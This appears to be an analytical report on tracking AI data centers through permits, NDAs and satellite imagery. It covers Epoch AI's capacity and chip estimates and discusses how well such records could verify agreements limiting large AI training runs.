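The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 2406* (2026) shows how a strict ban on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) might work. It would have voided prohibited NDAs, blocked permits and tax incentives for developers that used them, and required a declaration under penalty of perjury. But it might have left a loophole, because it still allowed agreements to protect information that state law already treats as confidential. The Senate rejected the bill 32 to 15 after Governor Kelly Armstrong testified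 that existing transparency laws were sufficient, according to News From The States' *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote* (2026).

California chose to require more reporting in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data center bills, including one on reporting and one on disclosing water use (CBS News, *California enacts data center laws giving communities more control over facilities*). These laws could produce new records even where an NDA exists.

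Local governments can act faster than states. Pima County adopted its 90-day policy after a leak revealed that Amazon was behind Project Blue, a $3.6 billion proposal that county officials had kept secret under an NDA. Big Rapids Township in Michigan bars its officials and employees from signing NDAs on matters of public interest or taxpayer funding, according to the AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals*. Commissioners in St. Louis County, Minnesota, which includes Hermantown, voted down a similar ban.

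Several companies have since voluntarily promised to stop using NDAs with local governments. Microsoft did so in March 2026, though it kept them for private land purchases. Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November (Saxena, 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). The pledges do not always cover partners and contractors. An OpenAI project in Wisconsin still relies on two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

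### Faster approvals

Some states are trying to force earlier disclosure, but other measures shorten the time between disclosure and construction. Louisiana's Lightning Directive speeds up cases for power plants, and the EPA has proposed dropping the federal notice requirement for minor permits. North Dakota Governor Armstrong signed a law that simplifies approval of on-site backup generation at data centers and other businesses, according to his office.

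President Trump has also ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centers. CBS News dates one such order to December 2025, but Kainz had described earlier ones in October of that year. Federal orders cannot replace a county's zoning vote, so they have a limited effect on the local record.

Bruce Hamilton, who directs the First Amendment Clinic at Tulane University, told Type Investigations that NDAs and accelerated permitting together remove as much public participation as possible. They also give outsiders less warning. If a project stays secret for 14 months and then needs two years of approvals and construction, an observer can see most of the process. If approvals and construction take only six months, the same 14 months of secrecy cover 70% of the process.

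## Estimating a cluster's size from records and satellite images

A developer can keep its name off the paperwork for two years, but a data center's cooling equipment is much harder to hide. Epoch AI measures this equipment in satellite images and combines the results with permits and company statements to estimate a site's computing capacity. By November 2026 it had covered 96 AI data centers this way, with a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power.

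### Finding a site and recognizing it

Most sites first appear in news reports, company announcements, commercial databases or social media posts, which often give only a city or county. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers looked through images of the county until they found a large patch of newly cleared land. They then compared the buildings there with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. Research on one site can also lead to others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

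A data center looks much like a warehouse from above. Epoch AI looks outside the building for a combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Substations are a less useful sign in China and the United Arab Emirates, where operators often put them indoors.

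Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites show land clearing and new roofs. Each pixel is ten metres across, and new images arrive every few days, weather permitting. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 cm, and commercial images cost from roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. An observer can therefore use the free images to watch for construction and buy commercial ones only when there is something to measure.

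Once the researchers have a precise location, they can search local permit databases for generator lists, blueprints and the number of planned buildings. They also collect company disclosures and sometimes use drone video or thermal images to see whether a building is operating.

### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment is a guide to IT power. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It predicts how much heat a unit can remove from features such as its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. The IT power of the site is then:

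IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. It is more than 1 but less than the peak PUE, the factor Epoch AI uses to convert IT power to facility power.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, offers a good test. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers there, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the model put their total capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute. By the industry's conversion, every 3 gallons a minute can carry away 4,396 watts:

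144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, which confirms the cooling capacity. IT power is less certain and could be anywhere from 175 to 210 MW at Google's default peak PUE of 1.2.

The method fails badly when the analyst gets the type of equipment wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and its model for towers gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI's cooling model also does not cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

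If a company discloses how many chips it has, Epoch AI can calculate IT power without counting fans:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 accounts for IT equipment outside the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this formula more than the cooling model but can rarely use it. It could for xAI's second Memphis site because SpaceX disclosed figures for the site in a securities filing. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the first phase had about 110,000 processors and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. Multiplying that by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. An image from September 2025, about six weeks before Epoch AI thinks the phase came online, shows 121 chillers that could support 200 MW, so the cooling estimate was about a sixth lower.

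Epoch AI still had the site at 239 MW in January 2026, so Musk's claim of a gigawatt cluster was premature.

By June 2026 there were three estimates for the same site. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power, the power equipment could support about 900 MW, and the phases in SpaceX's filing added up to about 830 MW of server power. That server power is equivalent to 946 MW of IT power, 11% more than the cooling estimate. Epoch AI treats the three estimates as consistent, and the gap is within the model's usual error, but they agree less closely than the unconverted figures suggest. The filing also described the largest phase in its total as a future expansion.

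At Colossus 1, the first Memphis site, the local utility marked an 8 MW substation and a future 150 MW one on a satellite image in July 2024. A third substation about as large as the second became visible later, and the utility confirmed in 2025 that xAI had asked for another 150 MW, bringing the total to 300 MW. The permitted turbines add 247.5 MW, for a combined 547.5 MW. Epoch AI estimates 340 MW of IT power, which implies about 476 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Neither the grid nor the turbines could supply that much alone.

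### From megawatts to chips at Abilene

Epoch AI had six sources for the power capacity of Stargate Abilene, some of them direct reports and others outputs of its cooling and chip models. They put each building's facility power at between 139 and 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy figure. The number of buildings is well established. Epoch AI notes that on 10 September 2026 an Oracle executive told investors the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW.

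The formula for the number of chips is:

chips = IT power ÷ (rated power of one chip × 1.74)

The 1.74 covers all the IT equipment other than the AI chips. The whole calculation for Abilene is then:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Facility power | 147 MW × 8 buildings | 1,176 MW |
| IT power | 1,176 MW ÷ peak PUE of 1.4 | 840 MW |
| Chips | 840 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) | About 402,000 |
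| Computing capacity | 402,000 chips × 2.53 | About 1.02 million H100-equivalents |

The 1,200-watt rating is for Nvidia's B200 chip, and figures from Memphis support it. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), 30,000 of these chips raised the site's IT power from 278 to 340 MW. The 62 MW increase works out to 2,067 watts per chip, or 1,188 after dividing by 1.74.

The last row compares the speed of the chips in an 8-bit number format that developers commonly use for training:

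H100-equivalents = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ 1.979 quadrillion

A B200 can do about 5 quadrillion operations a second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100. Nvidia normally advertises twice these speeds because it assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. Halving the advertised figure for only one chip would make the comparison wrong by a factor of two.

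The total is within 1% of Epoch AI's figure of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, but this is a weak check because the chip count probably came before the power figure. Epoch AI records 100,800 chips for one pair of buildings, or 50,400 each. Multiplying 50,400 chips by 1,200 watts, 1.74 and 1.4 gives 147 MW, so dividing 147 MW by the same factors just returns the original 50,400 chips. The database uses 144 MW per building, which is the 103 MW of IT power that Crusoe reported, multiplied by 1.4.

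A company's stated chip count can be ambiguous. Crusoe (2025) wrote that each building could operate "up to 50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a whole rack, so a literal reading gives 3.6 million chips and about 7.5 GW of IT power in one building. If the count refers to GB200 modules, which have two B200 chips each, the building would need about 209 MW, twice what Crusoe and Oracle reported. Only a count of 50,000 single chips fits the reported power, and Epoch AI finds that companies usually mean single chips when they use such phrases.

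The site's two substations, of 200 MW and 1 GW, provide more independent evidence. Their combined 1,200 MW is very close to the 1,176 MW in the calculation. Repeating the calculation with the lowest and highest of the six sources gives a range of 0.96 million to 1.31 million H100-equivalents, which is a fair measure of how uncertain the estimate would be without disclosures from Crusoe or Oracle.

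For a site under construction, the type of chip can affect the estimate more than the power does. Epoch AI infers the type from which company was buying which chips, and assumes that a chip goes into use about three months after its sale. The first 100,000 H100 chips in Memphis provided about 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and Abilene provides about 1,240. Epoch AI expects more efficient chips at Meta's Louisiana site, so its *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects about 2,540 there in 2028. With Abilene's chips, that site would have about 2 million H100-equivalents instead of the projected 4.1 million.

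Satellite images occasionally help identify the chips too. The later buildings at Abilene have the same design as the first ones but slightly larger chillers, which suggested to Epoch AI that these buildings hold the same number of servers with a newer chip, the B300.

### How far off the estimates are

Product specifications suggest that the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, because a cooling unit removes more or less heat depending on how fast its fans run. The errors have been smaller in the cases Epoch AI could check. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had another reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value.

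This range probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data after initially finding larger errors, and models often do worse on data they weren't tuned on. Some of the reference values are also estimates, and an earlier Epoch AI page gave the error as a factor of 1.5 or less. Epoch AI's other figure, that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, is a safer guide. For a site estimated at 500 MW, that means a range of 357 to 700 MW, and one site in five would fall outside its range.

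In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still support broad estimates of capacity. It cites Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1, which give a range of about 200 to 500 MW, against a published figure of 300 MW. Later results suggest that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power but mostly right about chips, since Epoch AI still has to get the type of chip from sales data or the companies.

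Forecasts of when a site will reach a given capacity can also be wrong. In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, would reach 1 GW of facility power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'*. Epoch AI's later figures imply that Colossus 2 did so between early April and mid-June, and Abilene some time after 10 September. All three were roughly two to four months late.

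Outside observers also struggle to tell when a finished building starts running. In an image from 24 March 2026, buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted them as operating on 17 April. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operating, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI now estimates that buildings 3 and 4 started on 23 May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported that they were still not online in June. The March image showed fewer cars parked beside them than beside the first two buildings, a hint that they were not yet running.

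When it has no better evidence, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, or later if the cooling or power equipment is not in place by then. Building 4 had a complete roof by 26 September 2025, so the rule alone would have given a start date in late February 2026, at least three months too early.

### The cost of a gigawatt

Epoch AI estimates a site's cost by multiplying its IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt. It uses this rate for all chip types and years because the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed. For Abilene's 824 MW, this gives $31.3 billion, close to the $31.2 billion in the database. The cost in the database is therefore the power estimate converted to dollars and provides no evidence of what the owner spent. Actual costs depend on factors such as the negotiated chip price, local wages and tax abatements.

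The rate in November 2025 was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing it by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, so nearly all of the apparent drop comes from the change of unit.

A separate model by Epoch AI estimates the yearly cost of a typical site with 1 GW of IT power. It spreads the capital cost over the life of the equipment:

annual capital cost = capital cost × recovery factor

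The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks, which wear out or become obsolete quickly, and 0.13 for buildings. Of the $38 billion, $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for buildings, which gives about $7.8 billion a year. The model's total, including operating costs, is $8.5 billion a year. It would be about $13 billion if the IT equipment lasted only three years.

Electricity is a small part of the cost. In the model, it costs about $590 million a year, assuming an average PUE of 1.14, 71% utilization and a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Capital costs about $650 million a month. A developer whose finished campus sits idle for a month waiting for the grid therefore loses more than it would spend on electricity in a year, which helps explain why so many developers apply for air permits to run their own turbines.

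### What the database misses

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity on 6 November 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%. It estimates the world total from chip sales. The database started a year earlier with 13 sites in the United States, which held about 15% of the world's capacity. According to Epoch AI, it had 86 sites and covered 44% in September 2026, so the ten sites added by November raised coverage by only about one percentage point. The new sites may have been small, and the world total was also growing.

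Some of the missing capacity is in data centers that opened before 2024, which Epoch AI mostly leaves out. Some is at sites that no news report or database mentions, or that are too small to get priority. Epoch AI warns that data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. It also leaves out planned sites where construction has not started, even those with a large air permit.

Coverage is also thinner outside the United States, since permit documents in other countries may not be online. The database does include some foreign sites. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which would be about 78,000 H100-equivalents.

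For the sites in the database, power is much better documented than use. All 96 have a figure for IT power, 86 have an entry for the owner of the chips, and 71 have one for the user. Some of those entries are labeled "likely" or "speculative".

### How early each record appeared

The table compares the three main cases. Construction dates come from Epoch AI, as do the dates when the first computers were running.

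| | Stargate, Abilene | Colossus 1, Memphis | Hyperion, Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction begins | 31 May 2024 | 24 April 2024 | 20 December 2024 |
| First public record of the project | 18 June 2024, tax amendment | 9 July 2024, utility's map of substations | 30 October 2024, application for gas plants |
| First dated application for generating equipment | 23 January 2025 | January 2025 | 30 October 2024 |
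| First computers running | 26 September 2025 | 11 August 2024 | January 2028, projected |
| Warning from construction | 16 months | Under 4 months | 36 months |
| Warning from the first record | 15 months | 1 month | 38 months |
| Warning from the generating application | 8 months | None; 5 months late | 38 months |

The Abilene column leaves out the 2021 tax deal because it described a bitcoin mine. Including it would add two and a half years. The site's first turbine permit probably dates from 2024, which would add a little to the 8 months. In Memphis, the utility's map gave no warning if the computers were already running in July, as the compilation of permit documents indicates.

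At Abilene and Memphis, an observer with free satellite images could have seen construction before the first of these records appeared. In Louisiana, the filing came seven weeks before construction because Entergy needed approval for power plants that take years to build. The amount of warning depended mostly on where the power came from. Outsiders had three years of warning when a cluster needed a new utility plant, but almost none when it used turbines on trailers.

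### Where filings are better and where images are

Filings are a better source than satellite images for buildings that do not exist yet. The developer Vantage is building a Stargate campus of ten buildings in Shackelford County, Texas. A satellite image from April 2026 showed roofing on the first building. State building registrations list completion dates of 18 April 2028 for the ninth building and 11 May 2028 for the tenth, and Epoch AI (2026) adds six months to each for installation and testing. This gives a schedule for 1,400 MW of IT power, most of it in buildings that could not yet be seen in satellite images.

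The delay to allow between a listed completion date and the start of operation depends on what the date covers. For building 2 at Abilene, Lockwood lists September 2025 for the shell and December 2025 for the data halls inside. Epoch AI used the December date as the start of operation, with no added delay. Using the September date in the same way would have put the start three months too early.

Epoch AI's estimate for Hyperion also depends heavily on filings. By April 2026 the first two buildings had roofs, but workers were still installing the cooling equipment. The documents give several figures for the first phase: a 1.8 GW grid load, a 2,064 MW campus in a credit rating report, and 2,262 MW of gas plants, which Epoch AI assumes are for backup. If Meta's peak PUE is 1.2, the grid load and campus figures imply 1,500 and 1,720 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's estimate is between these, at 1,632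 MW.

In September 2026 Epoch AI wrote that there was no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone would reach the 5 GW Meta has promised. That seems too cautious, given Entergy's pending application for seven more plants. It may be reasonable to leave the plants out of a forecast until the commission votes, but the application is evidence of what Meta intends to build.

Satellite images are better than records for establishing what is on a site today. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. The Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in an image from 3 April and that the visible steelwork was only nearing completion in August, though it allows that Khazna may define "steel structures" differently. The company first promised to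 be operating by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the end of the first phase to December 2026.

Images can also show that capacity has fallen, which a permit is unlikely to record. In September 2025, xAI was replacing chillers with cooling towers at Colossus 1, and a third substation was still unconnected. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's IT power from 340 to 268 MW for the period until November, when it expected the substation to start supplying power. Images also showed that Microsoft had paused work on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025.

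Satellite images don't show who owns a building, so analysts need documents to identify the owner. A change of user may not appear even in documents, because it requires no new construction or permit. In May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, which xAI had built to train its own models. The only change Epoch AI noted in an image from 15 June was some solar panels next to the building.

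## What the records can tell a rival AI developer

A rival developer would want to know about a change of user like the one at Colossus 1, because its main concern is whether a competitor is training a more powerful model than it admits. To learn that from public records, the rival has to find the site, estimate its capacity, work out who uses the chips, and judge whether that user is carrying out a large training run. Permits and satellite images are good evidence of the site and its capacity, but they often don't identify the user and provide almost no evidence about training.

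### What a capacity estimate can rule out

A cluster's capacity limits the training it can do:

largest possible run = H100-equivalents × 1.979 quadrillion operations per second × utilization × seconds

Assuming 30% utilization (the share of their top speed that the chips reach), the 1.11 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast, because one company would have to use the whole site for a single run. The figure also depends on the accuracy of the underlying power estimate, and Epoch AI's estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4.

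A site's power ceiling is mainly useful for ruling out large training runs. A rival can be fairly sure that a 100 MW site is not, on its own, hosting a run that would occupy a gigawatt of chips for three months.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the chips at Colossus 2, and SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding-tool company Cursor as users. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter Measured AI, describes the Memphis sites as a kind of utility for other AI companies. It reports that Anthropic leases about 325,000 GPUs for $1.25 billion a month, that Google has contracted for about 110,000 more, and that the startup Reflection and the US government also use some.

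A rival that assigned all of these chips to SpaceXAI would overestimate SpaceXAI and underestimate Anthropic by the same amount, so the estimated gap between them would be off by twice that amount. As with power contracts, a lease worth $15 billion a year is more likely to appear in the seller's securities filings than in a permit, but smaller leases can stay private.

The same gap exists in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that a campus in Inner Mongolia has 123,000 H100-equivalents, but says only that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, "possibly" owns and uses them. VNET, the data center company, has described the campus as oriented towards large language models and handling training-related requests, which suggests what the campus is for but doesn't identify whose models they are.

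### Whether a training run is under way

The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report relayed by TechNode (2026). The whole site is meant to reach gigawatt scale. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips for inference (running finished models to answer users) and has no current plans to train on them, though an observer might take a cluster of that size for a training site. Training would require much the same land, power and cooling, and DeepSeek could switch to it without submitting any new application.

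Signals from outside the building do not help much. During training, the chips constantly exchange data over the cluster's internal network. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that external traffic, such as dataset downloads, is modest and intermittent, and that an operator could disguise it or cut it off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that even with measurements of power use, inspectors would struggle to distinguish training from other work if a government were trying to mislead them. Scher and Thiergart think it could become feasible if the inspectors also had temporary access to the code.

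*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of chips are what the operator claims and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The second task includes accounting for what known data centers do as well as checking for hidden ones. Permits can help find a data center, but they can't show what its chips are being used for.

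Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence. The three technical ones are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements. The technical methods need much more research before they could withstand a determined cheat, so in the near term a rival would probably learn more about a secret training run from an employee than from any filing.

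### How small a site can outsiders find?

A developer that wanted to break an agreement might build an undeclared cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* examines how well outsiders could find such clusters at four sizes, from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 100. The main clue visible from above is the cooling equipment, which becomes less distinctive as the cluster shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
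|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor units beside a 12-metre container | 43% of US commercial buildings have comparable units |

Sites that nobody is trying to hide are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and detection quickly gets much harder below that size. If a developer or government actively conceals its sites, outsiders cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to the paper, although one at the top of this range would be difficult to hide.

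The 10 MW line comes from a single open study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that identifies data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). Because the sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range. The hit rate also doesn't measure how many factories and hospitals the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. The paper acknowledges that its figure rests on one analysis, that more effort might find smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods.

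The limit is also really a limit on power, so more computing fits below it as chips become more efficient. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Meta's Louisiana site in 2028, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need less than 5 MW of facility power.

How much a missed site matters depends on what the agreement forbids. The paper compares four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At 30% utilization, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10²⁴ in two days and 10²⁵ in less than three weeks, but it would need more than five years to reach 10²⁷. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10²⁷ in about six and a half months. Satellite images and permits could thus help considerably to enforce the loosest of these limits but would be of little use for the strictest.

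Electricity records have a similar weakness, because even a very large and steady load may not be an AI cluster. The paper cites 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some of which draw as much as 500 MW. Electricity records also leave out power generated on site.

Counting chips provides a check that doesn't depend on finding buildings. Epoch AI had counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. *How to Catch a GPU* expects that further work could trace much of the rest and leave around a million unaccounted for. This limits the size of a hidden cluster only loosely, since a million chips is about two and a half times the number at Abilene. National totals can narrow that limit a little. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate how many AI chips are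 in each country, though such data cannot show where in a country a cluster is.

### When developers know that rivals are reading

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database belong to companies that wanted power quickly and had little reason to hide evidence such as cooling towers. An agreement that relied on this evidence would give its members a reason to hide it.

A developer could begin by splitting a training run across small sites. Scher and Thiergart consider 100,000 H100 chips divided among 20 data centers of 5,000 each. Every site would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Clymer's classifier had no test cases in that range. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers, though with very fast connections between them. Slower links would reduce efficiency, but Scher and Thiergart argue that a government determined to cheat could easily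 tolerate an efficiency loss of, say, 30%. They also suggest that a state could find the power without using the public grid, since the US Navy has at least 100 reactors that can each produce tens of megawatts or more.

They conclude that monitors should concentrate on chips rather than data centers. Fewer than 20 factories make the relevant chips, and chips remain traceable whether they go into one large building or 20 small ones. This seems right for an agreement between hostile governments, but less clearly right for two companies that want some assurance about each other this year, since they can read permits and can't inspect the factories.

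Leasing is probably the easier way for a company to avoid notice, because it requires no construction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, data centers elsewhere in Asia have long rented computing power to Chinese companies, and the US Commerce Department recently tightened its rules on the practice. Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, has allegedly delayed releases as a result. If so, the rented chips mattered to its training, and a rival that had only counted data centers in China would have missed them. Local records where the chips are would at best identify the company renting them out.

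A developer that wanted to look strong could also mislead its rivals by applying for far larger permits than it meant to use.

### Huawei's site in Horinger

A developer could also choose a country that publishes little about individual projects. Officials in the Horinger New Area, a development zone in Inner Mongolia, mostly give totals, which do not show how much computing capacity each company has. They count 62 data center projects and about 150,000 petaflops of capacity, including 146,000 for AI, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior* (2026). A petaflop here is a quadrillion operations per second.

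*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) shows that an outsider can still learn a lot. It finds that one Huawei campus in the zone has cooling for up to 286 MW of IT power across four buildings. A third part of the campus, the North Zone, lacks the cooling that AI chips need, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* does not count it as AI capacity.

To tell which buildings were running, Epoch AI looked for water vapor above the towers, parked cars, and the coloured smears that moving cooling fans leave in satellite images. By August 2026 it judged that three of the four buildings were running. It then multiplied their capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in the New Area that are occupied, which gave 170 MW. The same adjustment reduces the 286 MW for all four buildings to about 216 MW. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's campus is as full as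 the average one nearby, but a flagship site could well be fuller.

Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports two physical checks on the power estimate, a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. If the substation can deliver at most 304 MW, that has to power the cooling too, so it fits 216 MW of IT power better than 286 MW.

The type of chip is harder to check. Epoch AI used Huawei's chip sales to infer that the three buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Huawei's documents support this because they describe servers built for its own chips and intended mainly for training and running large models. But if the buildings contained Nvidia chips as efficient as those at Abilene, 170 MW would power the equivalent of about 210,000 H100s, and the satellite images might look much the same.

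The official total provides another rough check on the estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei's campus. In the 8-bit format that Epoch AI uses, that comes to 160,000 petaflops, more than the 146,000 that officials report for AI in the entire zone. But officials may be counting in a 16-bit format, in which such chips run at about half the speed. The campus would then have roughly 80,000 petaflops, a little over half of the zone's AI capacity, which is plausible.

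One local record, the "completion acceptance filing", resembles an American building permit. According to a government announcement, the fourth building completed this filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI added three months for installing servers and projected that the building would start operating in late December. Chinese local governments release some dates, but an outsider has to find them one announcement at a time.

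There is little evidence about who uses the campus. Cottier and Bye think it probably serves a range of customers. Local officials say that more than 80% of the zone's computing capacity serves Beijing, 400 km away, but that does not identify the customers. Capacity may also be a poor measure of actual use. According to ABC Color, the Chinese technology company Tencent has estimated that GPUs in the country's computing centers are busy less than 30% of the time on average.

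Less efficient chips make a hidden site in China easier to find. At Horinger's ratio, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 21 MW of IT power, more than twice the level at which Clymer's classifier found every site.

### Why the largest sites remain hard to hide

A gigawatt site uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI. A developer that split this load among 6 MW clusters would need about 170 of them, each with its own building, staff and power supply, and every additional site would make it more likely that someone reveals the project.

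Secrecy about individual projects does little to change this. The Chinese energy company Envision is building an AI campus called Galaxy in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. An Al Jazeera investigation used satellite images to track the site from farmland and a small village in July 2025 to a partly operating complex about 15 months later, according to Lebanon24's *ستارغيت الصيني*. The research firm SemiAnalysis also visited the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.

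The campus is easy to spot, but published figures for its power capacity differ widely. Tom's Hardware gives 120 MW for the first phase and 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027, while Lebanon24 gives nearly 200 MW for the first phase and an eventual capacity of more than 2,000 MW. The customers are two unnamed internet companies.

Visibility at this scale would be enough if only the largest clusters mattered. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the developers with the most computing power may continue to have the most capable models, and suggest that in favorable conditions monitors might only need to watch the world's 50 largest data centers. They think monitoring will more likely have to expand, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 H100 chips to train today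 would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the smallest site that outsiders can expect to find.

The records are fairly reassuring for a rival that worries about being overtaken at the frontier, because a competitor would struggle to build the next largest-ever cluster in secret. They are much less reassuring about a fixed level of danger, which smaller clusters can reach a few years later.

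### What companies could agree to publish

Two developers that wanted to reassure each other through their filings would have to provide the information missing from them, starting with who uses the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include a register of chip locations and five include reports on how much computing power is used, but only two include know-your-customer rules, which would require companies that rent out chips to verify who their customers are.

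ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a scheme like this to know how China uses its computing power. Under that proposal, the information would go to the government, and a rival company might not see any of it. But landlords and tenants could also publish their leases, or at least the number of chips each tenant has. If both sides of a lease did so, outsiders could compare the two statements.

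Scher and Thiergart discuss requiring countries to declare every data center above about 5 MW, but object that the list would include classified government sites and hundreds or thousands of data centers that do no AI work. A voluntary agreement between AI companies would mostly avoid both problems, since each company would list only the clusters it owns or rents.

Declared capacity is more useful as evidence when others can test it, as Epoch AI did with SpaceX's figures for Colossus 2. Companies could publish power figures and the type of chip for each building, since the chip type can rarely be determined from images. They could also list the shell companies and permit numbers for each site so that a rival could check the original files instead of relying on a summary.

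None of this would show what the chips are doing. For that, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its work and a verifier reruns part of it. The operator then has to show that too little unexplained computing time is left for a forbidden run:

unexplained chip-hours = number of chips × hours − verified chip-hours

The standard of proof is demanding. A cluster of 100,000 H100 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If a verifier confirmed 95% of them, the remaining 10.8 million would still be enough for about 2 × 10²⁵ operations at 30% utilization, twice one of the proposed limits. The rerunning would also have to happen in a data center that both sides trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

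Whistleblower programs could start sooner. Baker and colleagues consider them simple, well supported by precedent and ready to use, although their effectiveness depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. A company could promise to let staff report an undeclared cluster or training run to an agreed outside body, much as some companies have promised to stop using NDAs with local governments. These reports could stay confidential, which matters because developers treat their construction pace as a commercial secret and may refuse to publish a full schedule.
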